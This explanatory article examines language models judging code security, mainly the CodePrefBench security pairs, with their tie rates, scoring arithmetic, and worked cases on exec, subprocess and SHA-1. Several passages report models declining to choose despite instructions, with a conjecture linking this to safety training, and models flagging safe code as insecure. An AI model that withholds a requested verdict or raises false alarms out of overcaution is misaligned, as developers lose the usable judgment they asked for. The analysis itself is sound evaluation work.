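# Language models as judges of code security: false alarms, missed flaws and tied verdicts

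## What a language model is asked when it judges code security

A language model judges code security when someone gives it source code and asks whether the code is safe. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave models two short pieces of Python that did the same job and asked which was more secure. One used the hash function SHA-1, and the other used the newer SHA-256. (A hash function condenses data of any length into a short fingerprint.) Most of the models whose answers the paper prints chose SHA-256, which specialists consider much safer.

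Developers and researchers now act on language models' verdicts about code security, and some of these verdicts are wrong. A model may report a flaw in code that has none, miss a real flaw, or rate two pieces of code as equally secure when they are not. Which of these errors can happen depends on the question the model is given.

### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and oracles

Official definitions of "vulnerability" vary. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists more than a dozen from official documents. Most describe a weakness that someone could exploit, but one covers any software error that permits unintended behaviour, and another reads, in full, "The inability to withstand adversity." Two careful reviewers could disagree about the same code because they used different definitions.

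For code, the distinction between a weakness and a vulnerability in MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* is more useful. MITRE is the American non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered list of kinds of weakness in software and hardware. A weakness is a general condition that can lead to trouble in many products, while a vulnerability is an instance of a weakness, in a specific product, that an attacker can exploit to do damage. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection in general, and a flaw of that kind in one release of one web shop's software is a vulnerability.

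The difference between a weakness and an exploitable vulnerability matters for judges because they often see only a fragment of a program. A fragment can be enough to show that a line has the form of a known weakness, but whether untrusted input ever reaches that line may depend on files the judge wasn't given.

Many security verdicts concern a call to an application programming interface (API), the set of functions that a library or an operating system offers to other programs. Some of these functions are risky enough that static analysers, which search source code for risky patterns without running it, look for calls to them. Each warning from a static analyser is called an alert. OpenStack's *subprocess_popen_with_shell_equals_true* documents a rule in Bandit, a static analyser for Python. The rule looks for the parameter `shell=True` to find places where a program starts another program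 through a command shell. An alert from such a rule may be false, because the rule matches a pattern in the text and does not prove that an attack would work.

To check whether a judge is right, researchers need an oracle, which is a source of reference answers to compare with the judge's. Liu and colleagues used a different oracle for each quality they studied. They ran tests to see which code was correct, counted processor instructions to see which was faster, and used static analysers to assess security. Other possible oracles are a reproducible crash and an expert's opinion.

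A failed test leaves little doubt that a program is wrong, but a clean report from an analyser is weaker evidence that a program is secure. A secure program must withstand every input an attacker might try, and a clean report shows only that none of the analyser's patterns matched. When a judge's verdict differs from the analyser's result, the judge is probably wrong, but not certainly.

### Why the same function can be safe or dangerous

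Programs often start other programs, such as a utility that looks up an internet address. One way is to pass the whole command as a line of text to the shell, the operating system's command interpreter. Some characters have a special meaning in the shell; on Unix systems, a semicolon ends one command and begins the next. If part of the line came from a stranger, they may be able to add a command of their own. This is called command injection, and MITRE lists it as *CWE-78*.

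Python's `subprocess.run` can start the address utility in two ways:

```python
subprocess.run(["nslookup", host])
subprocess.run("nslookup " + host, shell=True)
```

The first call passes the program's name and the host as separate items, without using a shell. According to Python's documentation, the library calls a shell only if the programmer asks for one, so special characters in `host` reach the utility as ordinary text. The second call joins everything into one line and asks for a shell. The programmer must then make the special characters harmless, which this code fails to do. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) gives a similar line as an example of what not to write. That line joins a user-supplied directory name to a listing command and passes the result on with `shell=True`.

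`shell=True` is not a vulnerability when the programmer typed the entire command and nothing in it comes from outside, because the shell then runs only what the programmer wrote. The Bandit rule partly accounts for this by examining the command text and adjusting the severity of its alert.

The first form is not safe in every respect either. Python's documentation warns that Windows may run a batch file through a shell even if the programmer did not request one. The utility might also treat a value that begins with a hyphen as an option, which is a separate weakness called argument injection (CWE-88). A verdict of "safe" therefore has to mean safe from a particular weakness under particular conditions.

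SQL injection has the same structure. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. If a program pastes outside input into the text of a query, the database can end up treating part of that input as SQL when it should be plain data, which is the condition that MITRE's *CWE-89* describes. The usual remedy is a parameterised query: the programmer writes the query with a placeholder in it and supplies the value separately. For some years Python's manual printed the unsafe and the safe version in one block of example code, and Mor (2016), in *sqlite documentation bug*, asked for the unsafe one to go, because a reader who only glanced at the block might use it. The two lines were:

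```python
c.execute("SELECT * FROM stocks WHERE symbol = '%s'" % symbol)
c.execute('SELECT * FROM stocks WHERE symbol=?', t)
```

Both call `execute`. The first uses the `%` operator to insert the value into the query text before the database receives the query. The second uses a question mark as a placeholder and passes the value separately, in `t`.

A judge that associates `execute` with danger will raise a false alarm on the second line. Treating placeholders as proof of safety can miss flaws, because a query can use a placeholder for one value and still paste another into its text. MITRE cautions that building query strings inside a prepared statement or stored procedure may bring the weakness back. To judge such a call reliably, a model has to follow each value from where it enters the program to where the program uses it, and know what the function does with it.

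### Three tasks and the errors they allow

The simplest task is the single verdict. The judge classifies one piece of code as vulnerable or not, and may also name a CWE number. It can report a vulnerability the code does not have (a false attribution) or pass code that has a real one (a miss). It can also make both errors at once, by correctly classifying the code as vulnerable but describing the wrong flaw. A yes-or-no score counts this as a success, but a developer who tries to fix the described flaw changes a harmless line and leaves the real problem in place.

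In a pairwise verdict, the judge compares two pieces of code and picks the more secure one. The prompt that Liu and colleagues used contains a description of the programming task, the two candidates, and a criterion such as security. The judge has to write brief feedback and then a conclusion, in fixed wording, that names one candidate as better. It can pick the wrong one. If it calls both secure, calls both insecure, or gives no usable choice, the verdict counts as a tie.

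Ties belong to this task alone, and even here the form of the output matters. Liu and colleagues also trained judges that answer with a single letter. Such a judge computes a probability for "A" and a probability for "B", given the prompt $x$, and chooses

$$
y_+ = \begin{cases} y_A & \text{if } P(\text{A} \mid x) > P(\text{B} \mid x) \\ y_B & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

This rule always yields a choice, however close the two probabilities are. A judge that writes its answer in sentences can say that neither candidate is better, even when instructed to choose one. Liu and colleagues give half a point for an undecided answer, because a coin toss would earn that much on average. A judge that gets 60 of 100 pairs right, 10 wrong and 30 tied then scores 75%, the same as a judge that gets 75 right and 25 wrong, although the second judge picks the wrong candidate more than twice as often.

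A tie can be correct, since two pieces of code can be equally good or equally bad. It is an error when only one piece has a vulnerability. The judge may have called both insecure, wrongly attributing a flaw to the safe piece, or called both secure, missing the flaw in the other. Readers need the judge's explanation to tell which mistake it made. Even when the judge correctly picks the better piece, that piece may still be unfit to use.

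The remaining task is to check a claim from another source. The claim may be an alert from a static analyser, a bug report with a crash attached, or another model's answer to a security question. The judge receives the claim, usually with the code it concerns, and decides whether it is true. It can confirm a false claim, repeating the false attribution, or reject a true one and so miss a real flaw that had already been found. Checking should be easier than searching because the claim tells the judge where to look. However, a judge that only checks alerts cannot catch a vulnerability that the analyser missed.

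Some designers let the judge abstain, which means answering "unsure" and passing the case to a person or another tool. An abstention differs from a tie because it leaves the question open, while a tie is a claim that the two pieces of code are equally secure, which may be wrong.

### Counting the errors

For single verdicts, and for checks of a claim, three rates describe most of what one wants to know. Suppose that a judge reads 100 pieces of code, of which 20 are vulnerable and 80 are safe, with these invented results:

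| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code | 16 | 4 (misses) | 20 |
| Safe code | 20 (false attributions) | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Recall is the share of vulnerable code that the judge flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of safe code that it passes, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged code that is truly vulnerable, here 16 out of 36, or about 44%.

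Recall means little without specificity. A judge that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a specificity of zero, and its warnings don't help the user tell vulnerable code from safe code. Precision, the chance that a warning is correct, is closest to what a developer experiences. In this example, more than half of the warnings are false even though the judge is right about three quarters of the safe code, and precision falls further as vulnerable code becomes rarer.

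### Why people use model judges, and for what

The alternatives to asking a language model are running the code and asking human developers. Running code gives firm answers, but Liu and colleagues point out that it is not always possible, because a snippet may be incomplete or may need particular hardware and exact software versions, which are hard to work out from the code and tedious to install. Human judgement requires experienced developers and a good deal of their time. Liu and colleagues estimate that having three developers compare one pair of programs costs $6.10 at California's minimum wage, and that asking the largest model they tested costs about a hundredth of that.

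Static analysers take few resources and check code without running it. However, they raise many alerts that somebody has to review, because a rule fires wherever its pattern occurs. A language model can read incomplete code and consider the lines around an alert, and it gives reasons that a person can check. Using language models as judges is now common enough that *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security aspects of the practice, went through 863 works.

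The most familiar use is code review, where a developer or project maintainer asks a model for a verdict before accepting a change, or has it sort a scanner's alerts. False alarms waste their time and, after enough of them, make them less willing to read the next warning. A single missed flaw is worse than a single false alarm and harder to notice, because nothing happens until someone finds the flaw.

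Researchers also use judges to score benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which they compare models. If a judge decides whether each model's code is secure, its errors affect the scores. Random errors make the ranking less precise, but consistent errors do more harm. For example, a judge that repeatedly flags a particular safe function as insecure will lower the score of every model that tends to use it.

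The third use is training language models. Developers collect pairs of answers with the better one labelled, then either train a model directly on those preferences or first train a separate preference model that can label many more pairs. If a judge supplies the labels and regularly marks the vulnerable version of a call as better, training will push the new model towards writing that version. A judge that keeps declaring ties does less damage, but its labels don't train the new model to prefer the safe call.

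## CodePrefBench: 207 pairs of code and the models that called them tied

The comparison of SHA-1 with SHA-256 comes from CodePrefBench, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues built to test judgments about which of two pieces of code is better. (The website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists the work as *Do LLMs Understand Code Preference?*) The benchmark has 1,364 tasks: 660 about correctness, 352 about speed, 207 about security and 145 about which code developers would rather use. On the security pairs, several models picked the safer code almost every time. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of Google's leading models at the time, called more than half of the pairs tied, and a team of human developers called nearly three quarters of them tied.

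### How 351 vulnerabilities became 207 pairs

Liu and colleagues built the pairs from CyberSecEval, a secure coding benchmark that Bhatt and colleagues published in 2023. It includes 351 pieces of Python in which static analysers had found a vulnerability. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to repair each piece, then ran the analysers again to confirm that the vulnerability was gone. They ended up with 207 pairs, each with one piece that the analysers flag as vulnerable and one that they don't.

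The whole benchmark contains only pairs with a clear winner, because the right answer for an evenly matched pair is ambiguous. Every tie on this test is therefore an error by the oracle's standard.

CyberSecEval's own instructions describe the insecure code, so using them would have skewed the comparison. One asks for a SHA-1 hash, and given that instruction, DeepSeek V2.5 preferred the SHA-1 version, which was insecure but was what the user had requested. Liu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o write a more general instruction for each pair that favours neither piece. They also removed the comments from the code and shuffled the order of the two pieces evenly, so that a judge would not benefit from habitually picking the first.

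The prompt required a choice and gave no wording for a tie. A program then searched each answer for words such as "better" and "neither" to extract the choice, and a tie counted as half a point. Liu and colleagues chose not to require a rigid data format because such formats may make the answers worse. They found no misread answers among those they checked by hand. Parsing errors are therefore unlikely to explain the large numbers of ties, and in most of them the model probably did decline to choose, despite its instructions.

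### From scores to counts

Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, scored 99.5%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 98.1%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 71.3% (±27.3). Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model whose weights anyone can download, scored 52.7% (±47.3). The majority verdict of three developers scored 59.7% (±37.0).

The figure in brackets looks like a margin of error, but it records ties. Let $R$, $T$ and $W$ be the percentages of pairs that a judge got right, tied and got wrong. The score $S$ and the bracket $b$ are then

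$$
S = R + \frac{T}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{T}{2},
$$

and because $R + T + W = 100$, a reader can recover all three percentages:

$$
R = S - b, \qquad T = 2b, \qquad W = 100 - S - b.
$$

For Gemini 1.5 Pro this gives 44.0% right, 54.6% tied and 1.4% wrong, or about 91, 113 and 3 of the 207 pairs. The bracket shows the range of possible scores if the model had been forced to choose every time, from 44.0% if it got every tied pair wrong to 98.6% if it got them all right. Sampling error is much smaller than this range. Tossing a coin for each of the 113 tied pairs would typically give a score within about 2.6 points of 71.3%.

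The same arithmetic works for every judge. Because of rounding, some of these counts may be off by one.

| Judge | Score (%) | Right | Tied | Wrong | Right when it chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 99.5 | 206 | 0 | 1 | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 99.0 | 205 | 0 | 2 | 99.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.1 | 203 | 0 | 4 | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 97.3 (±0.2) | 201 | 1 | 5 | 97.6% |
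| Llama-3-8B | 90.3 (±0.5) | 186 | 2 | 19 | 90.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.0 (±8.2) | 159 | 34 | 14 | 91.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 82.9 (±7.5) | 156 | 31 | 20 | 88.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 80.8 (±14.8) | 137 | 61 | 9 | 93.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.5 (±9.4) | 143 | 39 | 25 | 85.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.3 (±27.3) | 91 | 113 | 3 | 96.8% |
| Three developers | 59.7 (±37.0) | 47 | 153 | 7 | 87.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7 (±47.3) | 11 | 196 | 0 | 100% |

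One sentence in the paper conflicts with reading the bracketed figures as half the tie rate. Liu and colleagues write that models regarded up to 47.3% of the pairs as equally insecure. That is the bracketed figure for Gemma-2-9B, so under this reading the model would have tied 94.6% of the pairs.

The higher figure is almost certainly correct. For the developers, the paper gives both a bracket of 37.0 and a tie rate of 73.9%, and the first is half the second. DeepSeek V2.5's bracket of 0.2 also can't be a whole tie rate, because a single tie among 207 pairs is 0.48%. Half of that rounds to 0.2.

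### What a score near 50 can hide

A judge that tosses a coin for each pair also scores about 50% on this test, but it recommends the vulnerable code about 103 times. Gemma-2-9B scored 52.7% and never recommended it. All 11 of its choices were right, which rules out coin-tossing, since a coin would do that once in 2,048 attempts. But 11 choices are too few to show that the model is reliable, because a judge that is wrong one time in five would still get all 11 right about one time in twelve.

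Gemini 1.5 Pro is the more informative case because it made 94 choices. Only three were wrong, so its low score came almost entirely from ties. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27 points higher and made four wrong choices. The similar error counts don't mean the two models are equally good, because Claude chose on all 207 pairs, and the 94 on which Gemini chose may have been the easy ones.

The half-point rule can even place a more dangerous judge above a safer one. Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), scored 78.5%, seven points above Gemini 1.5 Pro. It picked the vulnerable code 25 times and Gemini did so 3 times. Which of them is preferable depends on what a tie costs. Suppose that a wrong choice costs 1 and a tie costs $c$. Gemini's total is then $3 + 113c$ and Mistral-7B's is $25 + 39c$, and the two are equal when

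$$
c = \frac{25 - 3}{113 - 39} = \frac{22}{74} \approx 0.30.
$$

The benchmark sets $c$ at 0.5, which puts Mistral-7B ahead. Gemini is the better judge if a tie counts as less than about three tenths of a wrong choice.

For a code reviewer, the penalty for a tie may well be that low, because a tie leads to a second look while a wrong choice puts vulnerable code into a product. It can't be zero, though, or a judge that tied every pair would count as perfect. The formula also leaves out the time a developer may waste repairing the safe piece after reading that both are insecure.

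A developer who uses the verdicts as labels to train another model can discard the ties and keep the rest. From these 207 pairs, Gemma-2-9B would supply 11 labels, all correct, and Mistral-7B would supply 168, of which 25 would train the new model to prefer the vulnerable version. Few developers could use a judge that labels only 5% of their data, so in practice they would use the less accurate Mistral-7B or look for a better judge.

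### Developers tied more pairs than most of the models

The human judges were 18 software developers. Two thirds had a degree in computer science, and 95% had more than two years of programming experience. 43% rated their Python as advanced and the rest rated theirs as intermediate. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided the verdict. Each developer spent about nine minutes on a security or speed task and just under seven on a correctness task.

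On the security pairs, the developers also reported high confidence in 80.8% of cases and very high confidence in the remaining 19.2%. But they tied 153 of the 207 pairs and chose the vulnerable code in 7 of the other 54.

Liu and colleagues say on the project's website that the developers were "unsure" about 73.9% of the pairs, but report in the paper that the developers marked those pairs as equally secure. The confidence ratings fit the paper's description better, so the developers were probably judging the pairs equal rather than abstaining. Developers who felt sure of a tie had no reason to ask a specialist.

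The developers noted that they could check correctness by testing the code by hand, but that security and speed were hard to assess without specialised knowledge. On the correctness pairs, they called 18.8% ties and chose wrongly in fewer than 6%, much better than any of the models. Their security results are consistent with their notes. A model that agreed with the developers every time would score below 60% on the security pairs, which matters for anyone who wants to use ordinary programmers as the oracle for a security judge.

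### Caution, fault-finding or ignorance

Why would a model decline to choose when the prompt tells it to? Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be safety training. An attacker could disguise a request for help as a harmless comparison, and a model that gives no clear answer is less useful to such a person. They offer this as a conjecture and ran no experiment on it, but their results for the other criteria allow a partial check. The models received the same prompt for correctness, speed and security, with only the criterion and the code changed. Doubling the brackets gives these tie rates:

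| Judge | Correctness | Speed | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.0% | 2.8% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.8% | 0.2% | 16.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 9.8% | 1.8% | 29.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.2% | 3.2% | 94.6% |
| Three developers | 18.8% | 10.6% | 73.9% |

For three of the four Google models, the tie rate rises sharply when the subject is security, which fits the conjecture. It also fits that the three models with the most ties all come from one company, which may have trained them in similar ways. Gemini 1.5 Flash fits less well because it tied about as often on correctness, where no attacker would gain from an answer.

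The content of the answers also suggests that the model is not withholding information that could help attackers. In the two Gemini ties that the paper reproduces, the answers discuss attacks openly. One wrongly describes both ways of starting a program as open to command injection, when only one is. The other, about hashing, mentions a theoretical timing attack instead of the known weakness of SHA-1. Identifying the safer snippet would hardly help an attacker more than these answers do.

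These answers look more like fault-finding. The prompt asks which piece is more secure, but a model can instead judge whether each piece is secure on its own. Almost any code has some possible weakness, so both pieces fail and the result is a tie. Questions about speed don't invite this mistake, because nobody expects a program to run without any delay. This would explain why security stands out in the table without any appeal to attackers. Safety training could still be involved, since a model that has learned to warn about risks will find more faults. The published results can't separate the two explanations, because that would require versions of one model that differ only in their safety training.

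A judge may also tie because it can't tell which piece is safer. This is the most likely explanation for the developers' ties, but the correctness results are evidence against it for the models. Gemma-2-9B was close to guessing on the correctness pairs, with about 46% right and 42% wrong, yet it tied only 12%. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose wrongly on 38% of them and tied 6%. These models usually picked a side even when they couldn't reliably tell which piece was better, so that inability alone is not enough to make them tie.

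A study from outside security shows that coarse scoring can make a judge tie answers it is able to tell apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scored each answer separately but used only about 20 different values, so 59.8% of the comparisons were ties. When the judge saw the same answers side by side and had to say which was better, ties fell to 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores had tied although the oracle preferred one answer. When the judge compared these pairs side by side, it made a choice on 97.9% of them, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

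CodePrefBench already shows the judge both pieces of code side by side, so Gemini tied 113 pairs despite that remedy. But a judge that labels each piece "secure" or "insecure" and then compares the labels is still scoring the pieces separately, on a scale with only two values.

### Training removed the ties

Liu and colleagues also trained four small models to compare code, using a method they call CodeFavor. It needs pairs in which one piece of code is known to be better, which they produced in two ways. The first started from commits, which are recorded changes to a program. Meta's Llama-3-70B explained each change, discarded the 8.1% that brought no clear improvement, and rewrote the code before and after each remaining change as a pair. The second started from drafts by the smaller Llama-3-8B, which the 70B model criticised and, if it saw room for improvement, revised. The resulting 62,236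 examples covered many qualities besides security, and none was a tie, because the later version always counted as the better one.

After training, none of the models called a pair tied, including those that write out their reasoning and could still have done so. The models that answer with a single letter had no way to produce a tie. Gemma-2-9B went from 11 right, 196 tied and none wrong to 200 right and 7 wrong. Training on either set of examples alone was enough to remove the ties.

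Training may have made Gemma better at telling good code from bad, as well as more willing to choose. It evidently made Llama-3-8B better at this. That model had only 2 ties before training, so it had almost nothing to gain from choosing more often, but it still improved from 19 wrong choices to 3 when it wrote out its reasoning. The experiment doesn't show how many of Gemma's 189 additional correct verdicts came from new skill and how many from a new willingness to choose.

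Training that removed the ties also introduced wrong choices, and their number depended on the kind of training. The single-letter version of Gemma-2-9B that learned from commits alone chose the vulnerable code 37 times, though it had never done so before training. Its score rose from 52.7% to 82.1%, a large improvement by the benchmark's rule, but a reviewer who relied on it would have received bad recommendations that the untrained model did not give. The version that wrote out its reasoning and learned from critiques made only 5 wrong choices, which for most purposes is clearly better than 196 ties.

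### The oracle and the pairs

The labels depend on static analysers, which can be wrong about either member of a pair. The original alert may have been false, so both pieces are secure. Or GPT-4o's repair may have removed the pattern that set off the alert but left a danger that no rule describes, so both are insecure. A tie would be a reasonable verdict in either case, but the benchmark would still count it as half an error. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) note in *Themis* that analysers can't catch flaws that depend on other components or on runtime behaviour.

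The best models' high scores don't show that the labels are sound. Mistral Large 2 agreed with the analysers on 206 pairs, but a model could do that by learning which functions analysers flag and preferring the piece that avoids them, whether or not anyone could exploit the other piece. Some of the developers may have called ties because they applied a stricter test and considered whether the particular snippet could be attacked. That is unlikely to explain all 153 ties, because most of the developers lacked the specialised knowledge to apply this test well.

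The pairs are also artificial in some respects. CyberSecEval has known defects. Some prompts ask for insecure code by design, and some comments and identifiers (the names programmers give to functions and variables) give away the label. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) lists these defects and uses a cleaned version of the benchmark because of them. Liu and colleagues dealt with the prompts and comments but describe no similar treatment of identifiers. They acknowledge that synthetic code limits the variety and realism of the test.

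The test is too easy to rank strong models. Each pair counts for about half a percentage point, and only three pairs separate Mistral Large 2 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which a model always continues with the most probable next piece of text, so the scores don't show how much the verdicts would vary under the random sampling common in chat products.

### Later results

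The most recent scores on these pairs come from Paul and colleagues, who included 173 of the 207 in a larger benchmark in May 2026. They tested reward models, which score answers so that developers can train another model to produce higher-scoring ones. A reward model scores one piece of code at a time, and the piece with the higher score wins.

Their own 14-billion-parameter model, Themis-RM-14B, got 96.5% of the 173 pairs right. Athene-RM-70B, a general-purpose reward model with five times as many parameters, got 80.9%. R3-Qwen3-14B, which reasons in words and writes its score as text, got 25.4%, or 44 pairs.

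That last result is half what random guessing would score. R3-Qwen3-14B might prefer vulnerable code, but it did almost as badly on readability, so a general cause is more likely. Paul and colleagues attribute the result to the coarse scores that such models write. If a benchmark gives no credit when two pieces of code receive the same score, a judge with many ties will fall far below 50%. Under such a rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro would have scored 44% on the original test, and Gemma-2-9B would have scored 5%. Frequent ties can therefore look like guessing on one benchmark and like a preference for the worse code on another.

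Models such as Themis-RM avoid the problem because they output a number with many decimal places, and because their training penalises equal scores. For a better piece with score $r_c$ and a worse one with score $r_r$, the main part of the penalty is

$$
-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.
$$

If the two scores are equal, the penalty is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. It shrinks towards zero as the better piece's score rises above the other's, and grows if the worse piece scores higher, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The method works even for very small models. Themis-RM-0.6B, with 0.6 billion parameters, got 86.7% of these pairs right, more than the 70-billion-parameter Athene. This suggests that a good judge can be cheap to run, but it also adds to the suspicion that a model can solve many of the pairs by recognising a few risky functions.

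Researchers have since assembled harder pairs from real projects, each consisting of a function before and after a security fix. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) uses several such collections, the largest with 5,705 pairs, and has models give one verdict on each function. This task has no "tie" option, but a model that finds fault with everything similarly fails to distinguish the two versions, because it flags both the vulnerable function and the patched one. As the study's title indicates, the score depends more on how readily a model flags code than on which model it is.

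Nobody appears to have published results on the CodePrefBench security pairs for the leading chat models of 2026. These models are much more capable than those of 2024, but on this test a new model could beat Mistral Large 2 by at most one pair. We can't infer from greater capability whether the successors of Gemini 1.5 Pro still call pairs tied, because in 2024 Gemini 1.5 Pro did so on more than three times as many pairs as the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash.

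## Three pairs judged wrongly: exec, subprocess.run and SHA-1

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues reproduce three of the 207 security pairs with some of the judges' answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the vulnerable code in one pair, and Gemini 1.5 Pro called the other two tied. The answers include reasons, so readers can see what went wrong in each case, which the scores alone don't show.

### A call to exec that only one snippet makes

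Python's built-in function `exec` runs text as Python code. According to Real Python's *exec()*, the text can be a full program. If part of the text comes from a stranger, the stranger can make the program that calls `exec` do anything it has permission to do.

Python's manual still had no warning about `exec` or the related function `eval`, which evaluates a single expression, in May 2024, when DanielRuf (2024) pointed out the gap in *New GitHub issue #118633 from DanielRuf*. DanielRuf had noticed it after reading a blog post about code injection flaws that generative AI had introduced. A copy of Python's source repository at remotebranch.eu contains the warning that the maintainers then added, which tells programmers that these functions execute arbitrary code.

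In the first pair, Code A calls `exec` and Code B does not. Mistral Large 2 pointed out the risk of arbitrary code execution and chose Code B. Claude's answer stated that both snippets use `exec`, and it chose Code A.

The false statement doesn't fully explain the choice. If both snippets had called `exec`, one would expect a tie, or a choice based on some smaller difference. By attributing `exec` to Code B as well, Claude missed the difference that should have decided the comparison, and probably chose based on something less important. The prompt required judges to write their feedback before their conclusion, so the mistaken sentence could have influenced the choice, though the reasons a model writes down are not always what produced its verdict.

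Claude can't have picked up the word from a comment in Code B, because the benchmark removes comments. The CodeFavor judge based on Mistral Nemo also chose Code A, but it answers with a single letter, so we can't tell whether it made the same mistake.

Liu and colleagues think this may be a rare slip, because Claude solved many similar tasks involving `exec` and `eval`. The totals support them, since Claude scored 98.1% and chose the vulnerable code in only four of the 207 pairs, including this one. Still, Claude was wrong about whether a short snippet calls a particular function, which is about the easiest fact to establish in a security review.

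### Two ways of starting a program

Both snippets in the second pair pass a process number, `pid`, to `ps`, a Unix utility that lists running processes. Code A uses `os.popen` and Code B uses `subprocess.run`. Gemini 1.5 Pro described both as open to command injection and declared a tie. Claude and the CodeFavor judge correctly chose Code B, while all three developers chose Code A.

The right answer depends on whether a shell interprets the text. `os.popen` always starts one. An old page of Python's manual, *Replacing os.popen*, gives the equivalent of `os.popen(cmd)` as `Popen(cmd, shell=True)`. `subprocess.run` also uses `Popen`, but it starts a shell only with `shell=True`, which Code B doesn't set.

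Liu and colleagues imagine a `pid` that contains a command to delete files, wrapped in the characters that make a shell run it. With `os.popen`, the shell would delete the files, but `subprocess.run` would pass the same characters to `ps` as a process number, and the command would not run.

Gemini's description would have been right for a slightly different Code B. The Python documentation's *subprocess* page and the Python documentation's *os* page describe several calls that look alike but treat outside input differently:

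| Call | Does a shell interpret the text? |
|---|---|
| `os.popen(cmd)` | Yes |
| `os.system(cmd)` | Yes |
| `subprocess.run([program, value])` | No, except for some Windows batch files |
| `subprocess.run(cmd, shell=True)` | Yes |
| `subprocess.run([cmd, value], shell=True)` | Yes for `cmd`; on Unix, `value` becomes an argument to the shell itself |
| `subprocess.getoutput(cmd)` | Yes |

A judge can't rely on the module name or the use of a list to tell whether a call is safe. `getoutput` belongs to `subprocess` but starts a shell even without `shell=True`, and `shell=True` changes what Python does with a list. A call with `shell=True` and outside input can still be safe if the programmer has quoted the input correctly, which `shlex.quote` does on some platforms.

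The exception for batch files is a fairly recent addition to the manual. In 2019 the manual still stated that the library would "never implicitly call a system shell", in a passage that aldwinaldwin (2019) quoted in Python's bug tracker. The exception doesn't support Gemini's judgment, because `ps` is a Unix program.

Gemini labeled both snippets vulnerable, which is false of Code B wherever `pid` comes from. A tie would be reasonable if `pid` came from the program itself and could only be a number, because both snippets would then be safe from command injection.

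The appendix gives no reasons for the developers' choice. None of them reported low confidence on any security pair, so they evidently didn't think they were guessing. The manual may partly explain their choice. Rebert (2014), in *os.popen & os.system lack shell-related security warnings*, complained that the entries for these two functions had no warnings about shells, although both run shell commands. By contrast, the current page on `subprocess` has a section on security and two instructions to read it before using `shell=True`. A programmer who learned from such pages could easily conclude that `subprocess` is the dangerous module.

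A language model might pick up the same association from the manual and the many guides that warn about `subprocess` with `shell=True`. One example in the current Python documentation replaces `os.popen` with `Popen` and leaves out `shell=True`, because the example is about return codes. All this is conjecture, and it doesn't explain why Gemini declared a tie while the developers chose the unsafe option.

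### SHA-1, SHA-256 and a timing attack

A SHA-1 fingerprint has 160 bits, which programs usually print as 40 characters. There are more possible messages than fingerprints, so some messages must share a fingerprint. Such a pair is called a collision, and many uses of a hash function are safe only if nobody can find one.

If a hash function with $n$ bits has no flaws, a person who hashes one message after another can expect the first collision after roughly $2^{n/2}$ attempts. That gives

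$$
2^{160/2} = 2^{80} \text{ for SHA-1}, \qquad 2^{256/2} = 2^{128} \text{ for SHA-256}.
$$

Even if both functions were flawless, finding a collision in SHA-256 would take $2^{48}$ (about 280 trillion) times as many attempts as finding one in SHA-1. SHA-1 also has flaws that make collisions easier to find. Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022) reports that researchers described a theoretical attack in 2005 and that it became practical in 2017. Vumetric's *Goodbye SHA-1* (2022) reports that a group from Google and CWI Amsterdam, a Dutch research institute, disclosed the practical technique.

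Collisions matter most for digital signatures, because a signature usually covers a document's fingerprint rather than the document itself. If someone signs a harmless document, the signature also fits any other document with the same fingerprint. SecurityWeek reports that certificate authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates for websites at the start of 2017. In December 2022, NIST announced that by the end of 2030 it will stop using SHA-1 to protect data. It recommends the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, and the SHA-3 family instead.

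Gemini rated the hash pair a tie. Its answer covered timing attacks, in which an attacker learns about secret data by measuring how long a program takes, but not the weakness of SHA-1. Liu and colleagues accept that such an attack is possible in theory but consider it less obvious and less practical than the difference between the two hash functions.

A comparison depends on how the two pieces differ. Suppose, as a simplification, that risks add up. Let $s$ be the risk that both snippets share, $a$ the additional risk of the SHA-1 snippet and $b$ that of the SHA-256 snippet. The difference between them is

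$$
(s + a) - (s + b) = a - b.
$$

A theoretical timing attack does not justify a tie. If the timing risk is the same in both snippets, it is part of $s$ and cancels out, however large it is. If it affects one snippet more than the other, the judge has to weigh it against an attack that researchers have carried out.

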